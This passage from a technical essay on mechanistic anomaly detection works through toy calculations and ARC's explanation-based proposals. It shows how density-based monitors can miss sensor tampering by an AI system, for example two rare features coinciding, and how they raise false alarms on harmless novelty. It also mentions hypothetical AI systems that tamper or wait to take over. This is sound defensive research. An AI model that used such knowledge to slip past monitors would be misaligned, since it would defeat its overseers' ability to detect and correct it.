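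Weighting all directions equally can hide a large shift in an important one, as a calculation by the author shows. If 4,096 activations follow a Gaussian, the squared Mahalanobis distance averages 4,096 and has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2 \times 4096} \approx 91$. Suppose tampering moves the activations five standard deviations from the mean in the one direction that controls the output, while the other 4,095 directions vary as usual. This adds about 24 to the squared distance, roughly a quarter of its standard deviation, so the input looks ordinary. A detector that measured only the important direction could flag the same shift with about one false alarm in 1.7 million inputs. To catch half of such cases with a 1 percent false alarm rate, a detector using the full distance would need a shift of about 15 standard deviations.

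Dividing by the covariance doesn't solve this problem, because a direction can vary a lot and affect the output very little, or the reverse.

### A rule that means and covariances miss

The nonlinear case has a very small example, which is also the author's own. Suppose three activations are always +1 or −1, and the trusted set contains these four combinations equally often:

$$(1,1,1),\quad (1,-1,-1),\quad (-1,1,-1),\quad (-1,-1,1).$$

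The product of the three activations is always +1. Each activation is +1 half the time, so it has mean 0 and variance 1. Any two of them agree half the time and disagree half the time, so every covariance is 0. The fitted Gaussian has mean zero and the identity matrix as its covariance, which makes the Mahalanobis distance simply

$$D(x) = \sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_3^2} = \sqrt{3}$$

for every combination of +1s and −1s. The point (−1, −1, −1) breaks the rule because its product is −1. Its distance is nevertheless √3, like that of every trusted point. Looking at the activations two at a time doesn't help either, since every pair of values in this point occurs in a quarter of the trusted inputs. The AUROC is 0.5.

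The example works only if trusted inputs follow the rule because of their content. If the network instead calculated the third activation from the other two, its fixed weights would make the rule hold on every input, and no tampering could break it.

A density model that reads every layer may also detect the change further along in the network, because if the output depends on the product, something in a later layer must depend on it too. If a later unit outputs exactly the product, it equals +1 on all trusted inputs and −1 on the anomaly, so even a Gaussian fitted at that layer would flag the change. The model is more likely to miss the change if the later layers never isolate the product and it contributes only a little to activations that also carry many other features. Its effect is then a modest shift in one direction among thousands, which weighting all directions equally can hide.

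### A coincidence among 10,000 features

In the second of the author's examples, there is no rule to break. A network has 10,000 features, each of which is active on one input in 1,000, independently of the others. Two of them are the sensor misfires from Xu's case. The surprise of an input is its negative log probability, measured here in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If $K$ features are active on an input, its surprise is

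$$S = 10{,}000 \,\ln\frac{1}{0.999} + K \ln\frac{0.999}{0.001} \approx 10 + 6.9K.$$

On normal inputs, $K$ averages 10 with a standard deviation of about 3.2. The surprise therefore averages 79 nats, with a standard deviation of about 22. Tampering activates two extra features, which adds 2 × 6.9, or about 14 nats, to the surprise, less than two-thirds of a standard deviation.

About 30 percent of normal inputs have 12 or more active features, so they are at least as surprising as an otherwise average input with the two misfires added. The detector's AUROC is 0.67. If it flags inputs with 19 or more active features, it raises false alarms on 0.7 percent of normal inputs and catches about 3 percent of tampered ones. An adversary who controls the rest of the input can make the tampering even harder to detect by activating fewer other features. With eight others active, the tampered input has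 exactly average surprise.

The density model in this example is exact, so fitting it better can't improve these figures. The misfires don't break any pattern in the trusted data, because independent features are sometimes active together. This pair is special because the network combines the two misfires into the reading that normally means "the diamond is here", and almost no other pair would produce that reading.

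Larger coincidences are easier to catch. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a hypothetical catastrophe that requires 20 features to be active at once, each with probability 1/100. If 20 such features were added to the 10,000 here, activating them all would raise an input's surprisal by about 92 nats, or more than four standard deviations, so a density score would easily catch it. The danger comes from mechanisms that need only a few rare features, because these add less surprisal than the ordinary variation between inputs.

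### Can a richer model learn the interactions?

A defender of density models can reply that a normalising flow or a diffusion model, unlike a Gaussian, can represent interactions among any number of activations. Given enough data, such a model could learn that the product of three activations is always +1, and then assign (−1, −1, −1) a very low density.

Research on how networks learn gives this reply some support. In the classification task in *Sliding down the stairs* (2024), networks learned differences in means first, then differences in covariance, and finally correlations among three or more variables. Learning these higher-order correlations took more than a million training steps in one setting but only about 10,000 in another, where the directions that carried them were correlated with directions the network could learn from covariance. A useful interaction is therefore easier to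 find if simpler statistics point towards it, which they do not in the example with three activations.

The amount of data needed also depends on whether there is a practical way to search it. *Learning from higher-order statistics, efficiently* (2023) considers data in $d$ dimensions that differ from Gaussian noise only in correlations of order four and higher. In principle, a number of samples proportional to $d$ can be enough to distinguish such data from noise. Algorithms that run in a reasonable time appear to need a number proportional to $d^2$, although this relies on an unproved conjecture. For $d = 4{,}096$ activations, ignoring constant factors, these are about 4,000 and 17 million samples. Luo and colleagues trained on a billion activations, so collecting 17 million is feasible for ordinary text, but it is much harder for a trusted set that people have checked for tampering.

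The number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of activations in each one. A covariance matrix covers all of the roughly 8.4 million pairs in a vector of 4,096 activations, but the vector also contains about 11 billion triples and more than $10^{29}$ sets of ten. These counts understate the problem, because features are often directions that mix many entries of the vector.

A program built to look for exact rules about triples would soon find the one in the example, even among 11 billion triples. If the activations are otherwise independent coin flips, an unrelated triple keeps a product of +1 through 50 inputs with probability $2^{-50}$, so the chance that any of the 11 billion does so by luck is about 1 in 100,000. But a general density model is not designed around a particular kind of rule, and the rule may be approximate or involve many more activations.

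Some rules may be too complicated for any practical model to learn. An example in an appendix to the ARC report uses a function $h$ whose output looks like a random coin flip to anyone who can't compute it. The first layer of a network outputs both $x$ and $h(x)$, and the second layer computes $h(x)$ again and checks that the two results match. They always do, but a model of the activations that can't learn $h$ has to treat them as unrelated, so it predicts a match only half the time. By the same reasoning, if an input contained $x$ and a code word that should equal $h(x)$, a density model that couldn't learn $h$ would give correct and incorrect code words the same score. The scores would differ only in a later layer, which contains the result of the network's own check.

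Density training also does little to make a model learn the rules that matter most. Its loss is an average over typical inputs, so learning a rule reduces the loss only as much as the rule improves the description of those inputs. ARC describes a hypothetical "lethality" feature that would help predict whether an AI system acts catastrophically but would be almost useless for modelling its normal behaviour, so a model trained with the usual loss could leave it out. ARC wants a loss more sensitive to differences that affect catastrophes, and lists defining one as a major open question.

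The diffusion models that Luo and colleagues trained show how hard it is to tell whether a density model has learned such things. One of their checks was the Fréchet distance, which compares only the means and covariances of real and generated activations. In the three-activation example, a generator that produced all eight combinations equally often would have a Fréchet distance of zero from the trusted set, even though half of its samples would break the rule. In a more demanding check, they partly replaced real activations with noise, used the diffusion model to restore them, and put the results back into Llama 8B. The language model's loss rose by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes activations using a few features from a large learned dictionary. This check is sensitive to errors in what the language model uses, but only on average over ordinary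 text.

Their main models also describe one token at one layer, so they can't represent a combination spread across positions unless the network has already brought its parts together. Halving the remaining gap between the loss and its estimated floor takes about 60 times as much computing power. They suggest flagging unusual activations as a future use of the models.

### When every input contains a new pair

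A richer model can't learn anything more in the example with 10,000 independent features. A detector might instead list every pair of features that were active together on the trusted set, and flag any input that activates a pair not on the list.

Any given pair of features is active together on one input in a million. In 100,000 trusted inputs, the pair is expected to occur 0.1 times, so the chance that it never occurs is $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90 percent. A harmless new input with 10 active features contains 45 pairs, about 41 of which will not have occurred in the trusted inputs. The detector will therefore flag nearly every harmless input along with the tampering.

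Collecting more trusted inputs reduces the false alarms but also removes the true alarm. With 10 million trusted inputs, only about 0.2 percent of harmless inputs would contain a new pair, but the two misfires would also have coincided about ten times by chance, so their pair would already be on the list. Someone could remove those inputs from the trusted set only if they already knew that this pair was the dangerous one. Checking triples instead of pairs would bring the false alarms back, because about 99 percent of triples would still be new after 10 million inputs.

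Xu suggested to Filan that if new inputs come from the same distribution as a million trusted ones, a detector can flag everything it has not seen before and still raise false alarms on only about one input in a million. That is roughly right for any single kind of event, because a more common one would probably have appeared among the trusted inputs. But as this calculation shows, it fails if the detector keeps a separate record for each of 50 million pairs, because almost every input contains a new pair. Xu recognised the difficulty and asked why every input isn't novel to an AI system when the world is "combinatorially vast". He gave what he called a handwavy answer, that the system abstracts and applies the same forms of reasoning to many different inputs. A detector would have to group inputs in the same way, but how often features occur together doesn't show which combinations the network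 treats alike.

A detector could instead look for new individual features. EleutherAI used a sparse autoencoder to count active features that had never been active in training, and this did about as well as plain Mahalanobis distance.

But suppose the designer knew that only 1,000 of the 50 million pairs affect the output, each through a unit that switches on when both of its features are active. A detector that monitored only these units would catch tampering with any of the 1,000 pairs. Its false-alarm rate would be about 0.1 percent, because at least one of the units switches on for about 1 in 1,000 harmless inputs.

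A density model of the full trace also includes these units. A simple model that treats each unit as independent of its two features counts the coincidence twice, which adds another 14 nats. This raises the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.81 and the share of tampering caught at the earlier threshold from 3 to 8 percent. An exact model gains nothing, because the two features already determine what the unit does. The information needed for near-perfect detection is available to both models, but the score adds it to the ordinary variation of 10,000 other features.

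A density model can therefore catch a new combination if it breaks a regularity that the model has learned, involves many rare features at once, or causes a large change in a direction that hardly varies on trusted inputs. It tends to miss a pair of rare features that is no less likely than millions of harmless pairs. Choosing the right features can help a lot. Cohen and colleagues describe each sample by the distribution of its elements, so that an unusual combination changes the description directly, and then apply a simple density score. This beat the previous best methods at finding images and time series whose parts are normal but whose combination is not. They could choose these features because they knew what kind of combination to look for. For a neural network, the choice depends on which combinations change the output. Two pairs can be equally rare on the trusted set when only one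 of them affects the output, so that information has to come from the weights or from experiments on the network.

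## Constructed cases: harmless new inputs processed in the usual way

A detector also has to avoid flagging harmless inputs. Strength 3, the claim that a threshold on a density score catches every anomaly at a tolerable rate of false alarms, is doubtful if harmless new inputs score as high as tampered ones. Xu gave Filan a simple example of a harmless new input. An AI system learns to add two numbers in training, and later receives two numbers larger than any in its training data. It adds them with the algorithm it learned. Xu doesn't want a detector to flag this, because the system is still doing roughly the same thing. But since the numbers are new, the activations that represent them will probably be new too.

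### Large numbers and unused directions

The author's small version of this case has one unit, which takes two activations, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and outputs their sum. On trusted inputs, the two activations are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. The Mahalanobis distance is then just the distance from zero, and a threshold of 3.03 flags 1 percent of trusted inputs. Now the input (6, 6) arrives:

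$$D(6,6) = \sqrt{6^2 + 6^2} \approx 8.5.$$

A trusted input lies as far out as (6, 6) about once in 4 quadrillion draws, so any usable threshold would flag (6, 6). Yet the unit has added the two numbers with its usual weights and returned the correct answer, 12. The input (6, −6) is equally far out, although its output, 0, is in the middle of the usual range. A better density model wouldn't help, because the Gaussian is exactly the right model of this trusted set.

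Li and colleagues criticize detectors built on classifiers for not testing whether an input comes from a different distribution. Here, even a perfect test of that wouldn't show whether the mechanism had changed, because (6, 6) comes from a different distribution and the unit still processes it as usual.

The false alarm can be much larger if the network has a third activation, $x_3$, that equals 0 on every trusted input and that no later unit uses. Because $x_3$ never varies, the covariance matrix has no inverse, so the researcher adds a small constant to each variance, say $10^{-6}$. An input with $x_3 = 0.01$ now lies 10 standard deviations from the mean, and one with $x_3 = 1$ lies 1,000 away. Neither value changes the output or any later activation. A large change in the complete trace therefore doesn't show that the mechanism changed, even though every change in the mechanism does change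 the trace.

Something similar happened in a real safety classifier, which Feng and colleagues combined with a Mahalanobis score. The classifier alone flagged none of the 500 harmless conversations in Swahili, but the combined detector flagged nearly all of them. So the classifier gave its usual verdict on these conversations even though its activations were highly unusual.

Nobody checked whether it also reached that verdict in the usual way, and real networks are probably more complicated than a unit that adds two numbers. *At the Edge of Understanding* reports that unfamiliar inputs, even ones with subtle typos, lead language models to rely on more spurious internal concepts, and treats this as a measure of how far a prompt has shifted from the training data. Some of the alarms on Swahili may therefore reflect a real but harmless change in processing.

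### What false alarms cost

Tampering is presumably rare, which makes even a low false-alarm rate expensive. Suppose someone tampers with 1 input in 10,000, and a detector catches 95 percent of tampering with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Out of a million inputs, 100 involve tampering and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 normal inputs. The share of alarms that are right is

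$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%,$$

or about 1 in 106. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500.

This detector would look excellent by the usual measure, AUROC, which is 0.998 if the scores of normal and tampered inputs follow bell curves of equal width.

The calculation also assumes that the 1 percent false-alarm rate, which the designer sets on trusted inputs, holds for all normal inputs. If 5 percent of harmless inputs are of a new kind and the detector flags 98 percent of those, the overall false-alarm rate rises to nearly 6 percent, and only about 1 alarm in 600 is correct. AUROC can hide this effect too. EleutherAI fitted detectors on easy questions and tested them on hard ones to see how a shift in the inputs affects them. If difficulty adds the same amount to every score, normal or anomalous, AUROC doesn't change, but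 a threshold set on easy questions could flag every hard one.

How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens after an alarm. Jenner (2024), in *A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection*, writes that flagging more than just the bad cases may often be fine as long as it isn't excessive, and that in some applications people can discard the flagged outputs. In *MAD Agenda*, Westover notes that many inputs in deployment will differ somewhat from those in training, and rejects any solution that flags a large amount of behaviour. He also worries about the response to a real anomaly, since turning off an AI system that people rely on for something important could be catastrophic. Turning it off after a false alarm would carry the same risk.

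Researchers studying image classifiers have dealt with harmless novelty by changing what the detector is meant to flag. *TrustLoRA* (2025) judges each case by whether the classifier's prediction is correct, so a detector should accept a photograph with unfamiliar snow or camera noise in the background if the classifier still gets it right. This doesn't work for the diamond, because the model's prediction is just as accurate when someone tampers with the cameras.

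### Scoring only what affects the output

Neyman noted in *Heuristic Arguments* that some directions influence behaviour much more than others. A detector could therefore ignore directions that don't affect the output. In the addition example, only the sum $x_1 + x_2$ matters. A detector restricted to this sum ignores $x_3$, and it lets (6, −6) pass because the sum is 0.

The restricted score still flags (6, 6). The sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$ on trusted inputs, so an output of 12 is 8.5 standard deviations from the mean, the same distance as before. Restricting the score removes alarms about novelty that the network ignores, but it can't remove those about novelty that the network uses in the normal way, such as Xu's larger numbers.

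Dropping directions also carries a risk of its own. Suppose the network's output is really

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + \max(0,\, x_3 - 1).$$

On trusted inputs $x_3$ is 0, and small changes to it have no effect on $y$. A designer who measured influence on the trusted set would conclude that $x_3$ doesn't matter and drop it. When an input then has $x_3 = 2$, $x_3$ adds 1 to the output by a route the network has never used before, and a detector that reads only $x_1 + x_2$ misses it. To find out that $x_3$ matters, the designer would have to examine the weights or try values outside the trusted range. So the reply can work, but only with knowledge of the network that a density model doesn't have.

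### Monitoring a narrower step

Another way to reduce false alarms is to monitor only part of the computation. Filan asked Xu to imagine that the devil appears in the vault and that the AI system can protect the diamond only by beating him at chess. The system's computation has never involved chess, so its planning will be new, but it shouldn't trigger an alarm.

Xu divided the computation into three parts. A policy chooses an action, a predictor works out what the cameras will show if the system takes it, and a classifier checks the predicted images for a diamond. He suggested leaving the policy out and asking only whether the action leads to the diamond appearing on camera "for the normal reason", though it may be there "for any reason". This would mean fitting a density model only to the activations that turn the predicted state of the vault into the predicted image. The chess game would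 then affect the score only through its result, a diamond in its usual place.

Filan objected that someone would have to find this step inside a network trained as a single piece, or build the network in separate parts from the start. Xu agreed that this version of the hope was not very plausible. He and Christiano would rather locate the step through the common cause of two sensors.

Where the step begins also matters. If it covers only how light travels from the vault to the camera, a robber can replace the diamond with a good fake and the detector will register no change, because the fake reflects light in the same way. A step that begins early enough to cover everything that kept the diamond in place includes the chess game again.

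Even a well-chosen step can contain harmless novelty. Filan pointed out that a helpful AI system might make electronics more reliable, or keep the people who watch the cameras healthy and alert, and so change how the sensors behave. Xu considered adding a sixth camera to the original five. By default, the system's definition of a safe diamond would depend only on the first five. The designers would have to supply a new trusted set in which all six cameras show that things are well. Xu thinks this can work if changes come slowly enough for people to check each one. It would fail if someone replaced every camera at once and nobody could tell whether the new ones were accurate.

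### Reviewing alarms and adding the harmless cases

Updating the trusted set in this way can be a general procedure. Xu described it roughly as follows:

1. Put every mechanism that occurs on the trusted set on a list of approved mechanisms.
2. Flag any input that involves something not on the list.
3. Have people inspect each flagged case.
4. If the case is harmless, add it to the list and carry on.

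As long as new inputs keep coming from the same distribution, Xu expects false alarms to fall roughly as one over the number of trusted samples, and this is easy to make exact for one kind of harmless event. If the event occurs with probability $p$ per input, the chance that it is missing from $n$ trusted inputs is $(1-p)^n$, so it causes a false alarm on a new input with probability

$$p\,(1-p)^n \le \frac{1}{e\,n} \approx \frac{0.37}{n}.$$

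An event causes the most false alarms when $p$ is about $1/n$. With a million trusted inputs, a single kind of event can cause false alarms on at most about 0.37 inputs per million, and a thousand kinds can together cause them on at most about 370 per million.

A density model scores each input instead of keeping a list, but it can achieve the same false-alarm rate. The designer sets aside $n$ trusted inputs that weren't used to fit the model, and flags only inputs that score higher than all of them. If a new input comes from the same distribution, it is as likely as any of them to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is at most $1/(n+1)$. Unlike a list of feature pairs, this works for any number of features, but the higher threshold misses more tampering. In the example with 10,000 features, a threshold of 29 active features produces less than one false alarm per million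 normal inputs, but catches only about 6 in a million tampered ones.

Both arguments fail when the distribution changes. The larger numbers may never occur in training, however extensive, and then suddenly appear in every input. Xu therefore limits the procedure to a world that isn't changing too fast, where reviewers can take their time and the AI system doesn't have to do new things that people can't understand.

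Feng and colleagues tried one round of review and addition on their Swahili conversations. Adding just 20 harmless examples to the Mahalanobis detector's data cut its false-alarm rate on Swahili from 98.4 to 7.6 percent, and the detector still caught as much misbehaviour as before. This result is the best evidence for the procedure, but the false-alarm rate remained well above the 1 percent they had set on familiar conversations. The test also included no harmful conversations in Swahili, so it can't show whether the detector would still catch those.

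That gap matters because approving one kind of input can also make the detector accept others. In the example with three activations, suppose the detector reads only those three, and a later unit switches on when $x_3$ is negative, which never happens on the trusted set. Reviewers approve harmless inputs with $x_3 = 1$ until these make up a fifth of the set. The refitted Gaussian has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4 for $x_3$, so 1 is now only 2 standard deviations from the mean and usually passes. But −1 is now only 3 standard deviations away, down from 1,000. If the detector flags 1 percent of the new trusted set, about 60 percent of inputs with $x_3 = -1$ will pass, even though reviewers have never seen such an input.

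The reviewers also have to recognise tampering, which is meant to make the cameras look right. In his post for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano concedes that people may be unable to supervise some cases adequately even after a detector has flagged them. A density model can help them a little. In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Jenner and his collaborators note that many detectors can identify what made the activations unusual, for instance an unusually large component in one direction. They suggest using interpretability tools to find out what that direction represents. In the example, the detector would identify $x_3$, but the reviewers would still have to work out what the network does with it.

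### When the mechanism is new but good

A detector that could recognise mechanisms directly would not flag (6, 6) or an unused $x_3$, because neither changes the mechanism. These false alarms are a weakness of density models in particular. The network does use a new mechanism on some other harmless inputs, and detectors based on explanations can flag those too.

Existing detectors that examine processing more directly also respond to novelty. Keenan and colleagues slightly change a network's weights and test whether its loss on a new input rises and falls with its loss on trusted inputs. They report that this method also catches inputs from outside the usual distribution, and they count that as a strength. It is one for some uses, but it also means that the method may flag a harmless input.

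Christiano found that an explanation-based method could raise false alarms even when nothing about the situation is new. In his example, a billion mechanisms contribute equally to the prediction that objects stay where they are. If the designers allow for a one-in-a-billion chance that tampering occurred in training, the method can't tell any one of these harmless mechanisms from tampering. He considers this problem mild and thinks a stricter limit on tampering in the training data would solve it.

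Christiano considers the problem much more severe when the AI system has to do something new. The diamond can appear safe because nobody tries to steal it, because someone tries and the system stops them with a clever defence, or because someone tampers with the sensors. Suppose the training data contain no robberies. A detector good enough to distinguish tampering from the clever defence may also distinguish the defence from an ordinary quiet day. It would then treat the defence as just as suspicious as tampering. Christiano worries that the detector may "work too well", since greater sensitivity to mechanisms makes the problem worse in this case. Xu told Filan that if the detector flags both building a wall and manipulating the sensors, the system can't do anything about the robber.

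Christiano still thinks the approach is useful. Flagging every unfamiliar situation for people to look at more closely may be acceptable if the aim is to catch an AI system that behaved well in training only because it could not get away with anything else. That isn't enough in the diamond case, because the system has to be able to act in situations the training data didn't cover.

Such situations may be the ones that matter most. In a comment on the Alignment Research Center post, Vaniver argued that people will typically want AI systems to do things for unusual reasons. A new drug for a previously untreatable cancer can't cure it "for the normal reason", because there are no earlier cures to compare it with. Vaniver allowed that there might be a normal reason for a patient to look healthy, but doubted that this would help with a design for a Dyson sphere, a vast structure built around a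 star to collect its energy. Christiano replied that the patient should appear healthy on camera for the normal reason, but doesn't have to stay healthy for the normal reason.

Describing mechanisms more broadly might avoid these alarms. Filan raised the brief armed revolt in Russia in 2023 and asked how an AI system should respond to an event unlike anything in its training. Xu answered that a system working as a journalist could report the revolt by its usual method, describing what its cameras show. That should raise no alarm, but making things up should. Filan was not convinced that this would work for a system in command of the Russian military, which would have to solve a problem it had never considered. Its reasoning might be the same as before only at a very general level. But at that level, a system that has always been waiting for a chance to take over is also doing the same thing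 when it takes over.

A former ARC researcher has described a case in which the boundary between normal and anomalous seems even harder to draw. A robber seizes the diamond with a swarm of nanobots (microscopic robots), which nobody used in the training examples. The AI system builds its own swarm and shoots the robber's down, and the diamond falls back into place without having left the vault. The researcher finds it hard to believe that any definition would count tampering as anomalous and this defence as normal.

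Others at ARC agree that a detector based only on a set of examples would probably raise false alarms in cases like this. The former researcher expects such false alarms constantly, perhaps whenever a robber brings a slightly different type of drill, while the others expect them only when something much more outlandish happens. The researcher isn't sure this disagreement has a definite meaning yet, because nobody has a nearly working algorithm to test it on.

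## Theory: testing the explanation instead of the activations

The unit that adds two numbers sets off a false alarm on the input (6, 6) because a density score measures how common the activations are. A test of the mechanism would instead check whether the explanation of the unit's behaviour on the trusted set still accounts for its output. That explanation is that the unit adds $x_1$ and $x_2$. For (6, 6) this gives 12, which is what the unit outputs, so the test would not raise an alarm.

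In his post for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano describes the task using a number $f(x)$ that the network computes and its average $\mathbb{E}[f]$ over the trusted set. For a new input $x^*$, the detector has to estimate how much of the difference $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ comes from the normal reasons. For (6, 6), the difference is 12, and addition accounts for all of it. Now suppose the unit has the extra term $\max(0, x_3 - 1)$, which is zero on every trusted input. The input (1, 1, 3) then produces 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, and addition accounts for only 2 of that. A density score flags both inputs, but this test flags only (1, 1, 3).

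The explanation has to start from the weights and the distribution of inputs. Christiano wrote in the comments on the Alignment Research Center post that it has to cover which activations are correlated and why that leads to the predictions, and that asserting that the network predicts well isn't enough. He doesn't expect a proof. For a network that simulates physics, for example, he doubts anyone could prove from the weights that objects stay where they are, but he thinks a weaker kind of argument should be possible.

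### Dropping parts of the explanation

Checking whether the full explanation covers a new output isn't enough. Tampering may have some small probability on the trusted distribution, and a thorough explanation would then include it as one more way for the diamond to appear safe. It would therefore cover tampered outputs too. Christiano's solution is to test smaller versions of the explanation:

1. Explain the behaviour, such as "the diamond appears safe", on the trusted set.
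2. Choose a number $\varepsilon$ larger than the share of that behaviour that tampering could account for on the trusted set.
3. Consider every part of the explanation that still accounts for at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the behaviour. Christiano calls these parts "plausibly good".
4. On a new input, find the plausibly good part that accounts for the least of the output. If it fails to account for the output, flag the input.

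Suppose the diamond can appear safe for three reasons that never operate together. In 60% of the trusted cases nobody enters the vault (reason A), in 39.9% a guard enters and leaves (reason B), and in 0.1% something happens that the designers don't understand (reason C). The designers set $\varepsilon = 0.01$, so a part of the explanation has to cover at least 99% of these cases.

| Reasons kept | Share explained | Plausibly good? |
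|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1.000 | Yes |
| A and B | 0.999 | Yes |
| A and C | 0.601 | No |
| B and C | 0.400 | No |
| Any one alone | 0.600 or less | No |

Both plausibly good parts contain A and B, so inputs on which A or B operates will pass. The part that contains only A and B doesn't account for an input on which C operates, so the detector flags that input without the designers having to decide whether C is tampering.

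When reasons don't overlap, as here, the rule flags every reason with a weight of at most $\varepsilon$. If the designers had set $\varepsilon$ to 0.0005, C would have passed, and if they had set it to 0.4, the detector would have flagged every visit by the guard. So this still tests rarity, but only how rare a reason is for one particular behaviour. In the example with 10,000 features, two misfires barely raised the density score because it also added up thousands of features unrelated to the sensors. Those features aren't reasons for the diamond to appear safe, so they don't affect this test.

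The procedure depends on what counts as a part. Christiano wants the choice of a part to be like picking terms from a sum, not like training a classifier that can sort individual cases arbitrarily. Otherwise, someone could choose the part "everything except the input now being tested". That part would cover nearly all of the trusted behaviour but fail on whichever input was being tested, so the detector would flag every input.

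Charlie Steiner asked in the comments whether this requires a second AI system to judge the first, and perhaps a third to judge the second. Christiano replied that it doesn't, because searching for an explanation and then searching for a part of it that fails are both problems in the class NP. A computer can check a proposed answer to such a problem efficiently, even if finding one is hard.

### Two sensors and a new defence

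In his interview with Filan, Xu applied the procedure to the camera and the scale. If each sensor misfires on one input in 1,000, the diamond accounts for all but about one in a million of the cases in which both sensors are on. Xu asks for an explanation that covers 99.9 percent of the variation in the network's behaviour on the trusted set, so the explanation can easily leave out the rare case where both sensors misfire at once.

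The reduced explanation still includes each misfire turning on its own sensor and leaves out only the interaction, in which the two misfires together make "both sensors on" true. On a tampered input, it therefore accounts for the camera being on and for the scale being on, but not for both being on. Xu admitted that this sounds absurd, but answered that an explanation of this kind has to reproduce how often things happen on the trusted set, not include every logical consequence of its contents. It can reproduce those frequencies almost perfectly without the interaction.

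The same trick doesn't work on an honest input. The two sensors are on together twice as often as they would be by chance, so any explanation that covers the trusted set has to keep the link from the diamond to the pair.

So far, the procedure would also flag a clever new defence against a robber, because the defence never occurred on the trusted set. Christiano's proposed remedy adds a condition. The chosen part of the explanation must still cover $1-\varepsilon$ of the cases in which both sensors look right on the trusted set, and it must now also explain each sensor's reading separately on the new input. Among the parts that meet both conditions, the detector looks for the one that explains the least of the agreement between the sensors. His version uses a camera and a pressure plate:

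| Link in the explanation | Can the detector drop it? |
|---|---|
| Diamond safe → camera and plate agree | No, because it explains their agreement on the trusted set |
| Clever defence → diamond safe | Not if there was a defence, because nothing else explains the separate readings |
| Tampering → camera looks right | Not if there was tampering, for the same reason |
| Tampering → plate looks right | Not if there was tampering, for the same reason |
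| Tampering → camera and plate agree | Yes |

With a clever defence, the detector has to keep the links from the defence to the diamond and from the diamond to the sensors' agreement. Every permitted part of the explanation therefore accounts for the agreement, and the input passes. With tampering, the detector can explain each reading without explaining why the readings agree, so it flags the input. The remedy distinguishes the two cases by whether the diamond is a common cause of the readings, however novel the defence is.

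Christiano set this idea aside until he has a fuller account of explanations. He thought it looked plausible for cumulant propagation, a method that carries means, covariances and higher-order correlations forward through a network layer by layer.

There are good reasons to doubt this remedy in harder cases. David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher who came up with the nanobot case, discusses them in a series of critical posts that Hilton (2025) recommends in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*. Matolcsi considers a related version of the remedy, which deletes parts of the AI system's plan and checks whether the predicted sensor readings still agree. Suppose a robber goes after the diamond and the cameras, and the system defends the diamond and each camera. If the detector deletes the defence of one camera, the robber tampers with that camera and the readings disagree. The readings would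 also disagree if the system itself had tampered with only one camera, so the detector flags an honest defence. Matolcsi says that ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution yet. He also doubts that the check would catch a system that hires people to do the tampering, because half of such a plan may achieve nothing instead of producing readings that disagree.

### Can mechanisms always be told apart?

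All of this assumes that someone can tell in a reasonable time which mechanism produced an output. In the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano looks for a case where no one could, and the closest he finds is a test for prime numbers.

The Fermat test checks whether $n$ is prime by choosing a smaller number $a$, computing the remainder of $a^n$ after division by $n$, and passing $n$ if the remainder is $a$. Every prime passes. With $a = 2$, the condition is

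$$2^n \equiv 2 \pmod n.$$

Below 1,000, all 168 primes pass, and so do the composite numbers 341, 561 and 645. Both 341 and 645 fail when the test is repeated with $a = 3$, but 561 passes for every $a$, which makes it a Carmichael number.

A prime passes because it has only one prime factor, itself. The number 561 passes by coincidence. Its prime factors are 3, 11 and 17, and subtracting 1 from each gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. Christiano treats these as two mechanisms for the same output. People who know only the Fermat test and search for a prime with another property that is rare among primes but common among composites may end up with a Carmichael number such as 561. Similarly, an AI system that searches for actions after which the cameras show happy people may find one that tampers with the cameras.

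In this case, the trace does contain evidence of which mechanism is at work. A computer wouldn't multiply 2 by itself 561 times. It would square repeatedly, doubling the exponent at each step and adding 1 to it where necessary. The last few steps for 561, and for the prime 593, are:

| Power of 2 | Remainder for 561 | Power of 2 | Remainder for 593 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2^{35}$ | 263 | $2^{37}$ | 516 |
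| $2^{70}$ | 166 | $2^{74}$ | 592 |
| $2^{140}$ | 67 | $2^{148}$ | 1 |
| $2^{280}$ | 1 | $2^{296}$ | 1 |
| $2^{561}$ | 2 | $2^{593}$ | 2 |

The value 67 shows that 561 is not prime, because 67² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561, yet 67 is neither 1 nor 560. If a prime $p$ divides $y^2 - 1 = (y-1)(y+1)$, it must divide one of the two factors, so $y$ leaves a remainder of either 1 or $p-1$. For the prime 593, the last value before the 1s is 592, which is $p-1$. For 561, we have 66 × 68 = 8 × 561, where 33 divides 66 and 17 divides 68, so this step also gives the factorisation 561 = 33 × 17. The Rabin–Miller test checks for values like 67, and repeating it with random values of $a$ detects Carmichael numbers too.

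A density model fitted to these remainders on primes would not score 67 as unusual, because remainders vary widely from one prime to the next and 67 is well within their range. It is suspicious because of its relation to $n$ and to the value after it, and the step at which this relation matters also changes from prime to prime. A flexible model might learn the rule from enough primes, since it is short. But the model's score would give the rule no more weight than many other regularities, whereas someone who knows the algebra needs to check only one number.

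Christiano would like to prove that different mechanisms can always be distinguished efficiently. When he wrote the post, he knew of no clear counterexample, but he guessed there was only about a 20 percent chance that some formal version of the claim is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. One reason is that such a claim would have consequences for everything from number theory to neural networks. The other is that in the primality example, a better test exists, but he sees no obvious way to get it automatically from the Fermat test. Doing so would mean discovering something about primes that people didn't know until the 1970s.

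Some mechanisms are easy to distinguish by experiment. In the comments on his earlier post, Christiano described matrices whose determinant is zero. Usually the zeros in the matrix are placed so that every product in the determinant contains one, but sometimes nonzero products happen to cancel. The author's smallest example is

$$\begin{vmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{vmatrix} = 0, \qquad \begin{vmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{vmatrix} = 1\cdot 4 - 2\cdot 2 = 0.$$

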